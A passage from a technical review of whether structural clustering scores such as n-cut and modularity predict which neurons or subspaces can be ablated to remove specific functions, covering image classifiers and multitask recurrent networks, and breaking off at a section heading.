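| Arithmetic, Csordás and colleagues | strong: the kept mask scores 100% | inverted masks, but a deleted adder's function survived when the outer layers stayed whole | measured as overlap between masks |
| Image classes, Csordás and colleagues | not tested for single classes | large, specific losses after deletion | finds only weights that one class alone needs |
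| Odd one out, Lepori and colleagues | the kept mask does better on its own check | the ablated network does worse on that check, in most cases | low overlap between checks in the network they analysed |
| Five rules, *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* | strong: modules also work when connected in new ways | single weights only | mapped by layer and rule |
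| Faces and objects, Dobs and colleagues | separate systems within one network, not tested in isolation | tested by ablation | early stages largely common to both tasks |

The two arithmetic tasks of Csordás and colleagues are the most useful for checking a structural score, because deletion has very different effects in the two tasks. One could compute the n-cut of the same trained networks and see whether it is lower for double addition than for the network that adds and multiplies. But this test would be easy to pass, because the two pairs in double addition have their own input and output units, and a score could detect these without reflecting anything about the hidden layers.

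A harder test needs networks that have the same inputs and outputs but separate their functions to different degrees, such as the networks trained with different sparsity penalties. Sparse graphs can look modular by chance, so one could compute each network's n-cut relative to shuffled copies. One could then delete each rule's entire module at once and measure the damage to the other four rules.

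## Ablating weight clusters and activation clusters in image classifiers

Ordinary image classifiers have no preset boundaries or list of subtasks, so they resemble the networks engineers want to edit more closely than the arithmetic networks do. Filan and colleagues measured how clusterable such classifiers are. Hod and colleagues, a largely overlapping team, then ablated the clusters and compared the damage with that from removing random groups of neurons. Their experiment is the most direct test of whether clusters in a network's weights are also functional parts.

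### How clusterable trained classifiers are

Filan and colleagues trained fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. They also trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and a larger one, of the VGG type, on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Some runs used dropout or an L1 penalty, which charges the network for the absolute size of its weights. In some cases they also pruned the network after training, until 90% of the weights were gone. The n-cuts below use 12 clusters and are averages over five runs:

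| Network and training | n-cut before training | n-cut after training | n-cut of shuffled copies | Runs that beat all 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 10.2–10.4 | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Same, pruned | 10.2–10.4 | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Same, dropout and pruning | 10.2–10.4 | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Same, L1 penalty and pruning | 10.2–10.4 | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
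| Small convolutional, MNIST | 10.90–10.95 | 10.69 | 10.67 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 8.45–8.63 | 8.19 | 3.82 | 0 of 5 |
| Same, dropout and pruning | 8.45–8.63 | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

Training alone barely changed how clusterable the fully connected networks were. The random walker in the n-cut's definition left a typical cluster on about 84% of steps after training, compared with 86% before. Dropout and pruning together lowered this to 70%. In both kinds of convolutional network, clusterability depended heavily on how the networks were trained, and most CIFAR-10 networks were less clusterable than their shuffled copies.

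The very low n-cuts of some shuffled copies probably come from isolated fragments. An L1 penalty leaves a few large weights, and shuffling scatters them, so small groups of neurons can end up nearly cut off from the rest and add almost nothing to the n-cut. Filan and colleagues saw the same effect in some real networks trained with an L2 penalty, which penalizes the squares of the weights. They retrained those networks until the n-cut was well above zero, because they thought the fragments misrepresented the bulk of the network. That choice is reasonable, but their L2 averages therefore leave out some runs.

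They also examined six classifiers already trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each had a lower n-cut than nearly all of its 100 shuffled copies, and was 1% to 7% below the copies' average. VGG-16 had an n-cut of 7.80, compared with an average of 8.21 for its copies.

One of their control experiments bears on whether a low n-cut reflects function. They trained networks on images of random pixels with random labels from 0 to 9. With 60,000 images, the networks could not learn the labels, and training did not change the n-cut. After pruning it was 9.34, the same as in the shuffled copies. With only 3,000 images, the networks memorized every label, and after pruning the n-cut was 8.75, compared with 9.15 for the shuffled copies. Pruned networks that had learned to read digits had a slightly higher n-cut of 8.88. Random labels have no subtasks that a person would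 recognize, so a network can become as clusterable as a working digit classifier without its clusters handling meaningful parts of the task.

Tasks with separable parts had some effect on how the weights clustered. Filan and colleagues squeezed two digit images side by side into one picture and trained networks to give the last digit of their sum. In a comparison task, both halves showed the same digit and the network only had to name it. After pruning, the networks that added had n-cuts about 22 standard deviations below the average of their shuffled copies, compared with about 3 for the others. With pictures of clothing, the differences were 15 and 9 standard deviations, although the networks that added had the higher n-cut in absolute terms. Mixing two datasets had no such effect. Networks trained both to read digits and to count vertical lines had n-cuts between those of networks trained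 on either task alone, whereas separate regions for the two kinds of picture should have produced a lower n-cut than either.

### Ablating one layer of a cluster at a time

Hod and colleagues built two graphs for each network, one from the weights and one from squared Spearman correlations between pre-ReLU activations. They clustered each graph in two ways, over the whole network at once and over one layer at a time together with its neighbouring layers. This gave four clusterings per network, with 16 clusters for the smaller networks and 32 for the ImageNet networks.

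A cluster from the whole network can span many layers. They split these clusters by layer and ablated one piece at a time, setting every weight into or out of its neurons to zero. They did the same to each piece's 19 size-matched random controls. Splitting makes the comparison with random groups fair, since some layers tolerate more damage than others. But it also means they never ablated a whole cluster, which is what the n-cut scores.

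They measured the damage in two ways. The overall drop in accuracy measures what they call importance. The class range is the largest drop on any one class minus the smallest. If removing a piece lowers accuracy on cats by 40 points and on ships by 5, and the other classes fall in between, the range is 35. A large range should mean that the piece matters more for some classes than others, which they treat as a sign of coherence, meaning that its neurons work together on one subtask.

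Each piece gets a percentile p based on how its damage ranks among that of its 19 random control groups. A piece that did more damage than all 19 gets p = 0.025, and one that did less than all 19 gets 0.975. The Fisher statistic is the average of −ln p over all pieces in a network. If the clusters were no better than random groups, all twenty percentiles would be equally common and the statistic would be 0.98. Its largest possible value is 3.69.

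The Fisher statistic rewards exceptional pieces and barely penalizes useless ones, so they also computed an effect measure for the typical piece. If x is the damage from a piece and μ is the average damage from its random groups, the effect measure is

2x / (x + μ)

averaged over the pieces. It lies between 0 and 2. A piece that costs 6 points of accuracy, when its controls cost 4 on average, has an effect of 12/10 = 1.2.

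The Fisher statistic and the effect measure can support opposite conclusions. Suppose a network has four pieces, and ablating a random group lowers accuracy by 4 points on average for each piece's controls. Ablating either of the first two pieces lowers accuracy by 12 points, more than ablating any of its controls. Ablating either of the other two doesn't lower accuracy at all, while ablating any of its controls does. The Fisher statistic is (3.69 + 3.69 + 0.025 + 0.025)/4 ≈ 1.86, which looks impressive. The effect measure is (1.5 + 1.5 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.75, so the average piece appears to matter less than a random group.

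The effect measure is also biased downward, which makes values slightly below 1 hard to interpret. Raising the damage from 4 to 8 increases a piece's effect from 1 to 1.33, but lowering it from 4 to 0 reduces the effect from 1 to 0. If random groups did no damage half the time and 8 points of damage the other half, their own effect would average 0.67 instead of 1. When damage varies unevenly across groups, the effect can therefore be well below 1 even if clusters and random groups behave identically. The Fisher statistic avoids this problem because it uses only ranks.

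### Important clusters that do not serve particular classes

Each cell below gives the lowest and highest value across the four clusterings:

| Network | Accuracy drop, Fisher | Accuracy drop, effect | Class range, Fisher | Class range, effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.46–2.13 | 0.88–1.12 | 0.91–1.03 | 0.65–0.70 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.10–1.73 | 0.81–1.08 | 0.70–0.94 | 0.53–0.64 |
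| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.15–1.56 | 0.68–0.96 | 0.97–2.12 | 0.41–0.70 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.66–2.54 | 1.06–1.21 | 0.49–0.70 | 0.79–0.88 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.29–1.42 | 0.93–0.98 | 0.92–1.13 | 0.96–0.98 |

After correction for the number of tests, the Fisher statistic for accuracy drops was significantly above chance in 19 of the 20 combinations of network and clustering. Clustering therefore finds some groups of neurons that a network depends on unusually heavily. For the typical cluster, however, the effect was more than two standard errors above 1 only in VGG-16 and for one clustering of the fully connected networks.

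For the class range, every effect was below 1, and the Fisher statistic was significantly above chance in only 2 of the 20 combinations. The bias of the effect measure may explain part of this, but not the VGG-16 results, where the Fisher statistics were also far below chance. Removing clusters from VGG-16 did more damage overall than removing random groups, but the gap between the worst-hit and least-hit classes was usually smaller. Removing one of these clusters to make the network forget a class would also do a lot of harm to its performance on other classes.

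The two exceptions both come from the CIFAR-10 networks, when Hod and colleagues clustered them by weights. With clustering across the whole network, the class range had a Fisher statistic of 2.12 and an effect of only 0.41, so a minority of pieces had very uneven effects on the classes while most had less uneven effects than random groups. The pattern held with 8 or 12 clusters instead of 16. A few clusters may serve particular classes. But a badly damaged network that labels every picture "cat" would also have a class range close to the maximum, even if the missing neurons had nothing to do with cats, because it would lose nearly all its accuracy on nine classes and none on cats. Accuracies for each class would distinguish these two cases, but the paper reports only the range.

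*Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Hod and colleagues, 2022), a workshop version of the work, concludes from these findings that image classifiers are often highly clusterable and locally specialized. Filan's 2024 thesis adds that not all the groups found by clustering are important and coherent. The lesion results fit the thesis better, and they support the claim of specialization only in the sense of importance.

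### Whether class is the right function to test

A classifier might be modular without having one module per class. A group of curve detectors like the one in InceptionV1 probably serves many classes. Such a module would look unspecialized on any test that compares classes, especially in early layers, which Hod and colleagues pooled with the rest. The class range also doesn't measure how many classes a piece serves. In CIFAR-10, if ablating one piece lowered accuracy by 50 points on cats alone and ablating another lowered it by 50 points on all six animal classes, the two pieces would have the same range.

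To look for subtasks other than classes, they used feature visualization, which starts from noise and gradually adjusts an image until it excites a chosen set of neurons as strongly as possible. If one image can strongly excite every neuron in a piece, those neurons probably respond to related features. They compared the excitation each piece reached with that of random groups. The Fisher statistic was significantly above chance in 15 of 20 combinations, reaching 2.23 on ImageNet and 2.67 on CIFAR-10. They then fed the optimized images back into the network to see whether it assigned them confidently to one class, and found significant results in only 4 of 20 combinations. They concluded that the clusters perform coherent subtasks that are not class-specific.

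The evidence is weaker for activation clusters. These clusters group neurons whose activations rise and fall together, so a single image can be expected to excite many of them at once. The largest effects, 1.33 and 1.38, came from activation clusters in the CIFAR-10 networks. The visualization is a more independent test for weight clusters, where the effects ranged from 0.87 to 1.10. The visualization also counts a strongly negative input to a ReLU as excitation, though the neuron then outputs 0.

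More importantly, feature visualization involves no ablation. It can show that a group of neurons prefers similar images, but not that removing the group stops the network from recognizing what those images show while leaving its other abilities intact. To test that, one would have to list a set of visual features, make test images for each, and measure how much ablating the group lowers recognition accuracy for each feature.

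Csordás and colleagues achieved some class-specific removal in networks trained on CIFAR-10 by deleting weights that only one class needed. They used different networks from Hod and colleagues, and their masks could pick out single weights instead of whole neurons. Still, the comparison suggests that the clusters are at least part of the problem. A classifier can contain weights that matter mainly to one class but don't form a cluster.

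### Clusters of near-copies

Redundant neurons may explain some of the importance that Hod and colleagues measured. For example, a layer of 100 neurons might detect ten features, with ten identical neurons for each. Clustering would probably group the ten copies of a detector together, and ablating that cluster would remove one feature completely. Ablating ten random neurons would remove, on average, one copy of each detector, weakening every feature by 10%, which the network could easily withstand. The cluster would therefore measure as more important than its random controls, even though it contains only copies of a single detector.

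They argue against this explanation. Clustering by activations should find copies more reliably than clustering by weights, yet the activation clusters were not consistently more important. In VGG-16, the weight clusters had the higher Fisher statistic, 2.54 compared with 1.89 for the activation clusters.

They also trained CIFAR-10 networks without dropout or an L2 penalty, which should contain fewer copies, and reported that importance and coherence remained. This second argument is hard to assess because the paper's tables of lesion and visualization results contain the same numbers for these networks, apparently through a copying error. Two such different measurements are very unlikely to give identical results. If the numbers belong to the lesions, the class range had an effect of 1.02 to 1.08 in three of the four clusterings, the only values above 1 in the paper.

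Hod and colleagues also note that importance and coherence may not be reliable signs of a specialization that people can understand, and that their method cannot identify what subtask a cluster performs or how clusters relate to each other. They recommend using it to screen for groups of neurons that deserve closer study. Screening requires only that some clusters be interesting, and the Fisher statistics show that some are. Someone choosing a module to delete needs to know which ones, and neither the n-cut nor the summary statistics identify them.

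### Upstream and downstream similarity

Hod and colleagues found no clear difference overall between the Fisher statistics from clustering by weights and those from clustering by activations. However, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) found in *Clustering units in neural networks* that the choice of graph greatly affects which neurons are grouped together.

They distinguish two ways in which a pair of units can be similar. Upstream similarity means that the inputs drive both units in the same way. Downstream similarity means that both units affect the output in the same way. For each layer they computed four measures, where hᵢ is the activation of unit i, xₐ an input pixel, yₒ an output and L the loss, the number that training reduces:

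- covariance (upstream): the absolute covariance of hᵢ and hⱼ over a set of images;
- input sensitivity (upstream): |average of Σₐ (∂hᵢ/∂xₐ)(∂hⱼ/∂xₐ)|;
- output sensitivity (downstream): |average of Σₒ (∂yₒ/∂hᵢ)(∂yₒ/∂hⱼ)|;
- loss Hessian (downstream): |average of ∂²L/∂hᵢ∂hⱼ|.

The averages are taken over images. The Hessian measures how much the effect of a small change to one unit depends on the state of the other, which is a small-scale version of the interaction between two ablations. Each measure also has a normalized form, which divides it by the geometric mean of the two units' similarities to themselves, giving eight measures in total. For each one, they treated the similarities as the edge strengths of a graph and searched for the division with the highest Q.

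A small network illustrates the difference. Its two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are independent and non-negative. Units h₁ and h₂ both copy x₁, and units h₃ and h₄ both copy x₂. The outputs are y₁ = h₁ + h₃ and y₂ = h₂ − h₄, which equal x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂.

| | Upstream modules | Downstream modules |
|---|---|---|
| Division of the hidden units | {h₁, h₂} and {h₃, h₄} | {h₁, h₃} and {h₂, h₄} |
| Q on upstream similarity | 0.5 | −0.5 |
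| Q on downstream similarity | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Zero ablation of the module containing h₁ | x₁ disappears from both outputs | y₁ disappears, y₂ is intact |

Each division is perfect for one choice of functions and as bad as possible for the other. Only the downstream modules are removable if the functions are "compute the sum" and "compute the difference", and only the upstream modules are removable if the functions are "use x₁" and "use x₂". The weight graph doesn't distinguish the two divisions, because its eight nodes and eight equal edges form a ring, and the best cut for each division gives the same n-cut (0.5) and the same Q (0.25).

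Lange and colleagues looked for this conflict in real networks. In an earlier version of the work, they trained 270 fully connected networks on MNIST, each with two hidden layers of 64 units, and kept the 249 that reached 80% accuracy. They used 30 training settings that varied dropout, an L1 penalty and an L2 penalty. The published version adds networks with layers of 256 units and networks with five hidden layers, for a total of more than 300.

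Within one layer of one network, the divisions that the eight measures produced were compared using a score from 0 for unrelated divisions to 1 for identical ones. The upstream measures agreed well with each other, as did the downstream measures, but the two families agreed little with each other. This held in the wider and deeper networks. Training increased the agreement between the families only slightly.

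Good and colleagues showed that a graph can have many different divisions with almost the same Q, so disagreement between divisions is not conclusive by itself. Lange and colleagues therefore also took the best division for one measure and computed its Q on the similarities from another, as in the toy table. The split between upstream and downstream appeared again, so it does not come merely from an arbitrary choice among equally good divisions.

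Much of the agreement among the downstream measures is present before training, which makes it less informative. In a ReLU network, a small change in a hidden unit changes the outputs linearly, so the Hessian depends on the same derivatives ∂yₒ/∂hᵢ as output sensitivity, weighted by terms from the loss function. The two measures are therefore related by construction, and their agreement is only weak evidence of what training did.

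They ran no ablations, and their downstream measures describe small changes around a unit's current activation, whereas an ablation can be a large change. They also warn that MNIST may not have a meaningful modular solution, and that the two kinds of similarity could agree better in larger networks with more structured tasks. So the experiment does not show which family predicts ablation damage, but it does show that the two families cannot both predict it well, at least if "damage" means the same thing in both cases.

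### Reconciling the two results

The two findings are compatible because Hod and colleagues compared the average quality of whole clusterings, while Lange and colleagues compared which units were grouped together. Two clusterings can share almost no groups and still contain equal numbers of unusually important groups.

Hod and colleagues did not test a purely downstream clustering. Their squared Spearman correlation is close to the normalized covariance, which is upstream. Their weight graph mixes upstream and downstream similarity, since an edge can link a neuron to its inputs or to the neurons it feeds. Within single networks, their weight and activation clusterings sometimes differed. On CIFAR-10, the class range had a Fisher statistic of 2.12 for clusters from the whole weight graph and 0.97 for clusters from the whole activation graph. The visualization results were better for activations,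 at 2.34 against 1.46.

Activity and weights can also differ in how clearly they divide a recurrent network into groups. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* trained networks to separate mixed signals, with a penalty on the information that two groups of neurons share. The paper reports a Q of 0.375 for the activity correlations, high enough to suggest clear modules. Its index of separation between the two groups' output weights averaged 0.173, with a standard deviation of 0.151, so in some networks the groups hardly differed in which outputs they fed. The two measures are on different scales, so their values can't be compared directly, but a clear division in activity evidently did not ensure one in the output weights.

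Downstream similarity is the closer of the two kinds to what an ablation measures, because both concern a unit's effect on the output. An engineer who wants to remove a network's ability to name a class should probably start with downstream similarity. Clusters based on activations are easier to compute and more common, but they group neurons by what they respond to, and a group that responds to wheels may feed the outputs for cars, trucks and airplanes.

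### High Q from redundancy

Lange and colleagues predicted that dropout would lower Q by spreading each function over many units. Instead, it raised Q more than either weight penalty did, especially for the upstream measures, though the effect was smaller in the networks with wider layers. The number of clusters barely changed, but the contrast between similarities inside and outside clusters grew. They concluded that dropout makes the units in a cluster behave like near-copies of one another, and they suggest that this may also explain why dropout lowers the n-cut in Filan and colleagues' experiments.

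This is the situation in the imagined layer with ten copies of each detector, and it matters when comparing scores across training recipes. A network trained with dropout can have a higher Q than one trained without it only because each of its clusters holds more spare copies. Removing a whole cluster would then remove all the copies at once, which helps deletion if the cluster serves a single function. But the higher Q is not evidence that it does, because two clusters of near-copies could each feed every output.

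### Comparing networks with each other

Neither Filan and colleagues nor Hod and colleagues checked whether more clusterable networks have more specific clusters. Their published figures allow a rough comparison, since both papers used the same ready-made ImageNet networks and trained similar smaller ones. The second column below gives each network's relative clusterability in standard deviations, with negative values meaning more clusterable. The Fisher statistics are for clusters from the whole weight graph:

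| Network | n-cut relative to shuffled copies | Accuracy drop, Fisher | Class range, Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ImageNet | −21.7 | 2.54 | 0.49 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | −4.0 | 2.13 | 0.91 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | −2.2 | 1.42 | 1.13 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | +0.8 | 1.29 | 0.84 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | +1.1 | 1.50 | 2.12 |

Among the five networks, the more clusterable ones tend to have more important but less class-specific clusters. Clusterability has a rank correlation of 0.7 with importance and −0.7 with the class range. With only five networks, a correlation at least this strong in either direction arises by chance about 23% of the time, so neither trend is established. The two papers also used different numbers of clusters, and the networks differ in size, data and training. Still, the only kind of network with significantly class-specific weight clusters is the least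 clusterable of the five, the opposite of what we would expect if the score were useful.

A proper test would need many networks that share an architecture and a task. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* comes closer than the classifier studies, with 30 independently trained networks for each condition and ablations of every weight. It tracks its modularity score M at five points in training, for four penalty strengths, and reports that correlations between units' responses changed differently from layer to layer and did not move steadily in one direction. It does not correlate a structural score with ablation specificity across its networks, although it has the data to do so. More broadly, according to *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026), researchers usually judge modularity by a proxy, such as whether single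 neurons prefer one function, rather than by direct intervention.

Filan and colleagues had already found a way to produce suitable networks. Before training, they gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags at random, then multiplied the weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6 and those between neurons with the same tag by 4.6. This leaves the average absolute weight unchanged. They then trained the networks as usual. On MNIST, the n-cut after pruning was 5.75, compared with 8.88 for ordinary initialization, with nearly the same test accuracy (98.3% and 98.4%). The method had much less effect on convolutional networks.

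Networks with and without the tags differ greatly in n-cut but little in accuracy, so ablating their clusters would show whether better separation makes damage more specific. This is a demanding test because the groups come from random tags unrelated to the digits. Filan and colleagues did not ablate these clusters. They also trained networks with a penalty on the second, third and fourth eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian, because lowering these should also lower the n-cut, but they did not ablate those networks' clusters either. After pruning, the penalty lowered the n-cut from 7.11 to 5.51 and test accuracy from 93.4% to 89.6%.

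## Activity clusters and subspaces in multitask recurrent networks

Image classifiers have no agreed list of functions, so a failed ablation may mean only that the experimenter tested the wrong functions. Neuroscientists avoid this problem by training one recurrent network on many short tasks and measuring its accuracy on each. Later work has built on a 2019 experiment in which a team from New York University, Columbia and Stanford trained networks of 256 recurrent units on 20 tasks, most of them common in animal experiments.

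On each trial, the network receives directions on two rings of 32 input units, a signal for whether to wait or respond, and one active unit that identifies the task. It answers with a direction on a ring of output units, and the answer is correct if it lies within 36 degrees of the target. Six of the tasks matter here:

- Go: respond in the direction of the stimulus.
- Anti: respond in the opposite direction.
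- DM1 (decision-making): two stimuli appear on the first ring, and the network must choose the stronger.
- CtxDM1: stimuli appear on both rings, and the network must ignore the second ring. CtxDM2 is the reverse.
- DlyDM1: the same as DM1, but the stimuli appear one after the other, with a delay between them.

All 20 tasks share the same recurrent units and outputs, so the wiring does not dedicate any part of the network to a particular task.

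### Task variance

A unit's task variance measures how much its activity depends on the stimulus during a task. To compute it, the experimenter switches off the noise, presents every stimulus of the task, computes the variance of the unit's activity across stimuli at each moment, and averages over time. A unit that outputs 1 for half the stimuli and 3 for the other half has a task variance of 1, and a unit that outputs 5 for all of them has a task variance of 0.

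Dividing a unit's 20 task variances by the largest gives it a profile of numbers between 0 and 1, and k-means groups units with similar profiles. The 2019 study chose the number of clusters that maximized the distances between clusters relative to the distances within them, and found about 15 in an example network. *Decoding the Enigma* (2023) applies a similar procedure to models of working memory and finds 8 clusters.

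These clusters differ from those that activation-correlation clustering finds, because two units that respond to different directions may correlate weakly but still have the same profile if they are active in the same tasks.

For a pair of tasks, the fractional task variance (FTV) of unit i is

FTVᵢ(A, B) = [TVᵢ(A) − TVᵢ(B)] / [TVᵢ(A) + TVᵢ(B)]

where TV is the task variance. It runs from −1, for a unit that varies only in task B, to 1, for a unit that varies only in task A. For Anti and DM1, most units in the 2019 networks lay near one end or the other. For DM1 and CtxDM1 they formed one broad peak around 0, which suggests that these two tasks use overlapping units.

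Both measures describe what drives a unit but not how the unit affects the rest of the network. The unit that always outputs 5 has no task variance, but setting it to zero removes a constant input from every unit it feeds, which could make the network fail the task.

### Which tasks fail

"Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks" (2019) tested each cluster by setting its units' outgoing weights to zero and measuring performance on all 20 tasks. One cluster was specialized for the Anti tasks, and two others for decisions about stimuli on the first and second ring, respectively. A fourth supported decisions both with and without a delay. The clusters therefore corresponded more closely to steps shared by several tasks than to single tasks.

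The team examined CtxDM1 and CtxDM2 in more detail and found that most units fell into three groups: those active mainly in CtxDM1, those active mainly in CtxDM2, and those equally active in both. Ablating the first group made the network fail CtxDM1, ablating the second made it fail CtxDM2, and ablating the third disrupted every decision-making task.

The first two groups excite themselves and strongly inhibit each other, and both feed the third. The graphs of Filan and colleagues ignore the sign of a weight, so a structural score such as the n-cut could penalize dividing the first two groups, even though ablation separates them cleanly.

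### The activation function

To see how general the clusters were, the 2019 team trained 256 networks, covering every combination of four activation functions, two architectures, two ways of setting the initial weights, four strengths of a penalty on weights, and four strengths of a penalty on activity. The activation function, which turns a unit's summed input into its output, affected the number of clusters most. More than 80% of the networks with ReLU or softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, had more than five clusters. About 80% of those with tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1, or ReTanh, which replaces tanh's negative values with 0, had only two, the fewest the algorithm allowed. The weight penalty had much less effect, although a similar penalty separated functions in the five-rule arithmetic network.

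The team could not explain the difference. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) studied how the networks' activity changes over time and offered one explanation in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*.

### Shared dynamics

Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on 15 of the tasks, after simplifying the input, which ruled out the other five. They looked for fixed points, which are patterns of activity that stay the same as long as the input does. To remember a direction, for example, a network uses a ring of fixed points. Its activity settles at the point on the ring that corresponds to the stimulus and stays there after the stimulus disappears. They call such a structure a dynamical motif.

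Researchers tested whether two tasks share a motif by changing the task input in small steps from one task's value to the other's and tracking the fixed points. They counted the motif as shared if the fixed points moved smoothly and kept their stability. Tasks that required remembering a direction shared one ring of fixed points, and tasks that required remembering a category shared a pair of fixed points. Larger networks without noise also shared motifs, so a shortage of units did not cause the sharing. The test can miss shared motifs because a different path between the two inputs might connect fixed points that this one does not.

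Driscoll and colleagues then computed the variance separately for each period of a task, such as stimulus, memory and response, and clustered the units again. Ablating one cluster impaired only tasks with a delayed response. In a task that requires remembering a direction and then responding in it, this ablation hardly moved the fixed points during the stimulus period, but during the response period it stopped the ring of fixed points from turning towards the directions of activity that drive the output. Ablating a cluster for the Anti step left the fixed points of ordinary memory tasks nearly unchanged.

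These results explain why the damage was specific, but they come from six example ablations in one network. In two of the six, Driscoll and colleagues combined neighbouring clusters, and they acknowledge that the cut-off between clusters is arbitrary. They compared each damaged network with the intact one, not with networks that had lost the same number of randomly chosen units.

Shared motifs make it hard to delete a single task. In the task that Driscoll and colleagues call MemoryAnti, a network must remember a direction and then respond in the opposite one. MemoryAnti shares its Anti step with one task and its memory with another, so ablating the cluster for either would damage other tasks as well. Cutting the input that identifies MemoryAnti would spare the other tasks, but the network could probably relearn MemoryAnti quickly. When Driscoll and colleagues trained 256-unit networks on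 every task except MemoryAnti and froze the weights, the networks could learn it by adjusting only the 256 weights from one new task input. Earlier training on just two tasks, one with the Anti step and one with the memory, worked about as well. When the earlier training lacked the Anti step, learning was much slower or failed.

That experiment tested learning rather than deletion, but it is close to an ideal recovery test because the network had never learned the missing task. Some tasks would be better candidates for deletion. For example, matching two identical directions used a motif that no other task shared, and networks could not learn this task as well from a new input alone. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* has since adopted the 15 tasks as a test case for methods that infer a network's dynamics, partly because their shared structure is known.

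### Clusters that no unit belongs to

Driscoll and colleagues found much the same pattern of similarity between task periods in tanh networks as in softplus networks. They concluded that tanh networks also have clusters, but ones "not aligned to unit axes". In their account, a network keeps computations from interfering by giving them activity patterns at right angles to each other. Multiplying two such patterns' activations unit by unit and adding the products gives zero.

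If activations cannot be negative, the terms in the dot product of two activity patterns cannot cancel, so the patterns are orthogonal only when no unit is active in both. Separate computations then need separate units. With tanh, the patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal even though each uses both units. The constructed ReLU network with two mixed signals avoided this restriction by adding a constant of 10 to each unit, but Driscoll and colleagues penalized high activity, which discourages such constants.

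ReTanh is a difficult case for this account because most ReTanh networks in the 2019 experiment had only two clusters, even though their units cannot go negative and Driscoll and colleagues' non-negative networks had sparse variance matrices. The two experiments used different penalties on activity. The only tanh and ReTanh networks that learned all 20 tasks in 2019 also had gates controlling what they remember, and these gates might have affected the clusters. It is therefore unclear whether clusters form because activations cannot be negative or because they do not level off.

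### Searching for subspaces

If the functions of a tanh network occupy tilted directions, one should be able to find those directions and ablate them. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla search for them at three levels of generality. They write the activations as a vector h and look for a matrix Q such that

Qh = z = [z_A, z_B, z_res]

Here z_A should carry function A, z_B should carry function B, and z_res holds everything else. The levels differ in the kind of Q they allow:

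- A permutation only reorders the units, so z_A is a set of units.
- An orthogonal matrix rotates the space, so z_A is a set of directions at right angles to z_B.
- A bounded linear map can also stretch and skew the space, up to a limit on the ratio between its strongest and weakest stretch.

Every permutation is a rotation if we count reflections as rotations, and every rotation is a linear map. The most restrictive level at which the functions separate therefore shows how the network arranges them.

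A rotation may not be enough to separate two functions. Suppose that two units hold h₁ = a + b and h₂ = b, where a and b are the signals for the two functions. The linear map z_A = h₁ − h₂ and z_B = h₂ separates them perfectly. A rotation gives two perpendicular axes, and removing one leaves only the activity along the other. Removing a completely requires keeping the direction (0, 1), and removing b completely requires keeping (1, −1). These directions are not perpendicular, so no single rotation can do both.

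The search for a pair of tasks has four steps:

1. Freeze the trained network and record its activations on trials of both tasks.
2. Start from the FTV ranking, placing the units most specific to task A in z_A and those most specific to task B in z_B. The linear search starts from the rotation found before it.
3. Adjust Q and two linear readouts for 2,000 rounds, so that one readout can produce the correct output for task A from z_A alone, and the other can do the same for task B from z_B.
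4. Every 100 rounds, estimate how selectively the subspaces would damage the two tasks, and keep the best version so far.

Step 3 rewards sufficiency but does not require z_B to be free of information about task A. Step 4 directly selects for selective damage. The search was therefore optimized for something close to the result that the experiment reports, so the result needs strong controls.

To ablate A, Saha and colleagues run the whole network on new trials. At every timestep, they compute z, set z_A to zero, and convert the result back into activations with Q⁻¹ before the network continues. Intervening once would not be enough, because a recurrent network could rebuild the missing activity from its inputs and remaining state. This is zero ablation in new coordinates, so spoofing is still possible.

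### The double dissociation index

They summarize the four drops in accuracy in a double dissociation index:

DDI = max( min(Δ₁ˢᵉˡ, Δ₂ˢᵉˡ) − max(Δ₁ᶜᵒˡ, Δ₂ᶜᵒˡ), 0 )

Each Δˢᵉˡ is the drop on the task that an ablation targets, and each Δᶜᵒˡ is the drop on the other task. The index is the smaller target drop minus the larger off-target drop, or 0 if that difference is negative. In the invented table, ablating module A causes drops of 55 and 2, and ablating module B causes drops of 3 and 48, so the index is 0.48 − 0.03 = 0.45. Unlike the contrast, the index is small when all the drops are small.

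The index's maximum depends on the task. In the direction tasks, a random answer is right 20% of the time, because the accepted range covers 72 of 360 degrees. If random answers are the worst outcome of an ablation, a network that starts at 95% accuracy can lose only 75 points, so the index cannot exceed 0.75.

Saha and colleagues trained networks of 256 units on 11 of the tasks, all to above 95% accuracy, and applied the search to Anti and DM1:

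| Search | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Units ranked by FTV | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Best permutation found | between 0.59 and 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Bounded linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The activity measure correctly predicted which network had units that one could ablate selectively. The absolute FTV was 0.74 in the softplus network and 0.39 in the tanh network. In the tanh network, 30% of the units still counted as specialized because their absolute FTV was above 0.5, but a unit can reach 0.5 while its activity varies a third as much in one task as in the other. Ablating these units did so much off-target damage that the index was 0.

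FTV did not predict whether the functions could be separated at all. A rotation or a linear map produced a clear double dissociation in the tanh network, where single units had produced none. This agrees with Driscoll and colleagues' explanation and is stronger evidence because it comes from ablation.

In the softplus network, the linear map scored slightly below the rotation, even though the search for the map started from the rotation and kept the version with the best estimated score. The estimate therefore does not always rank versions in the same order as the final ablation.

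### Could the search create the separation?

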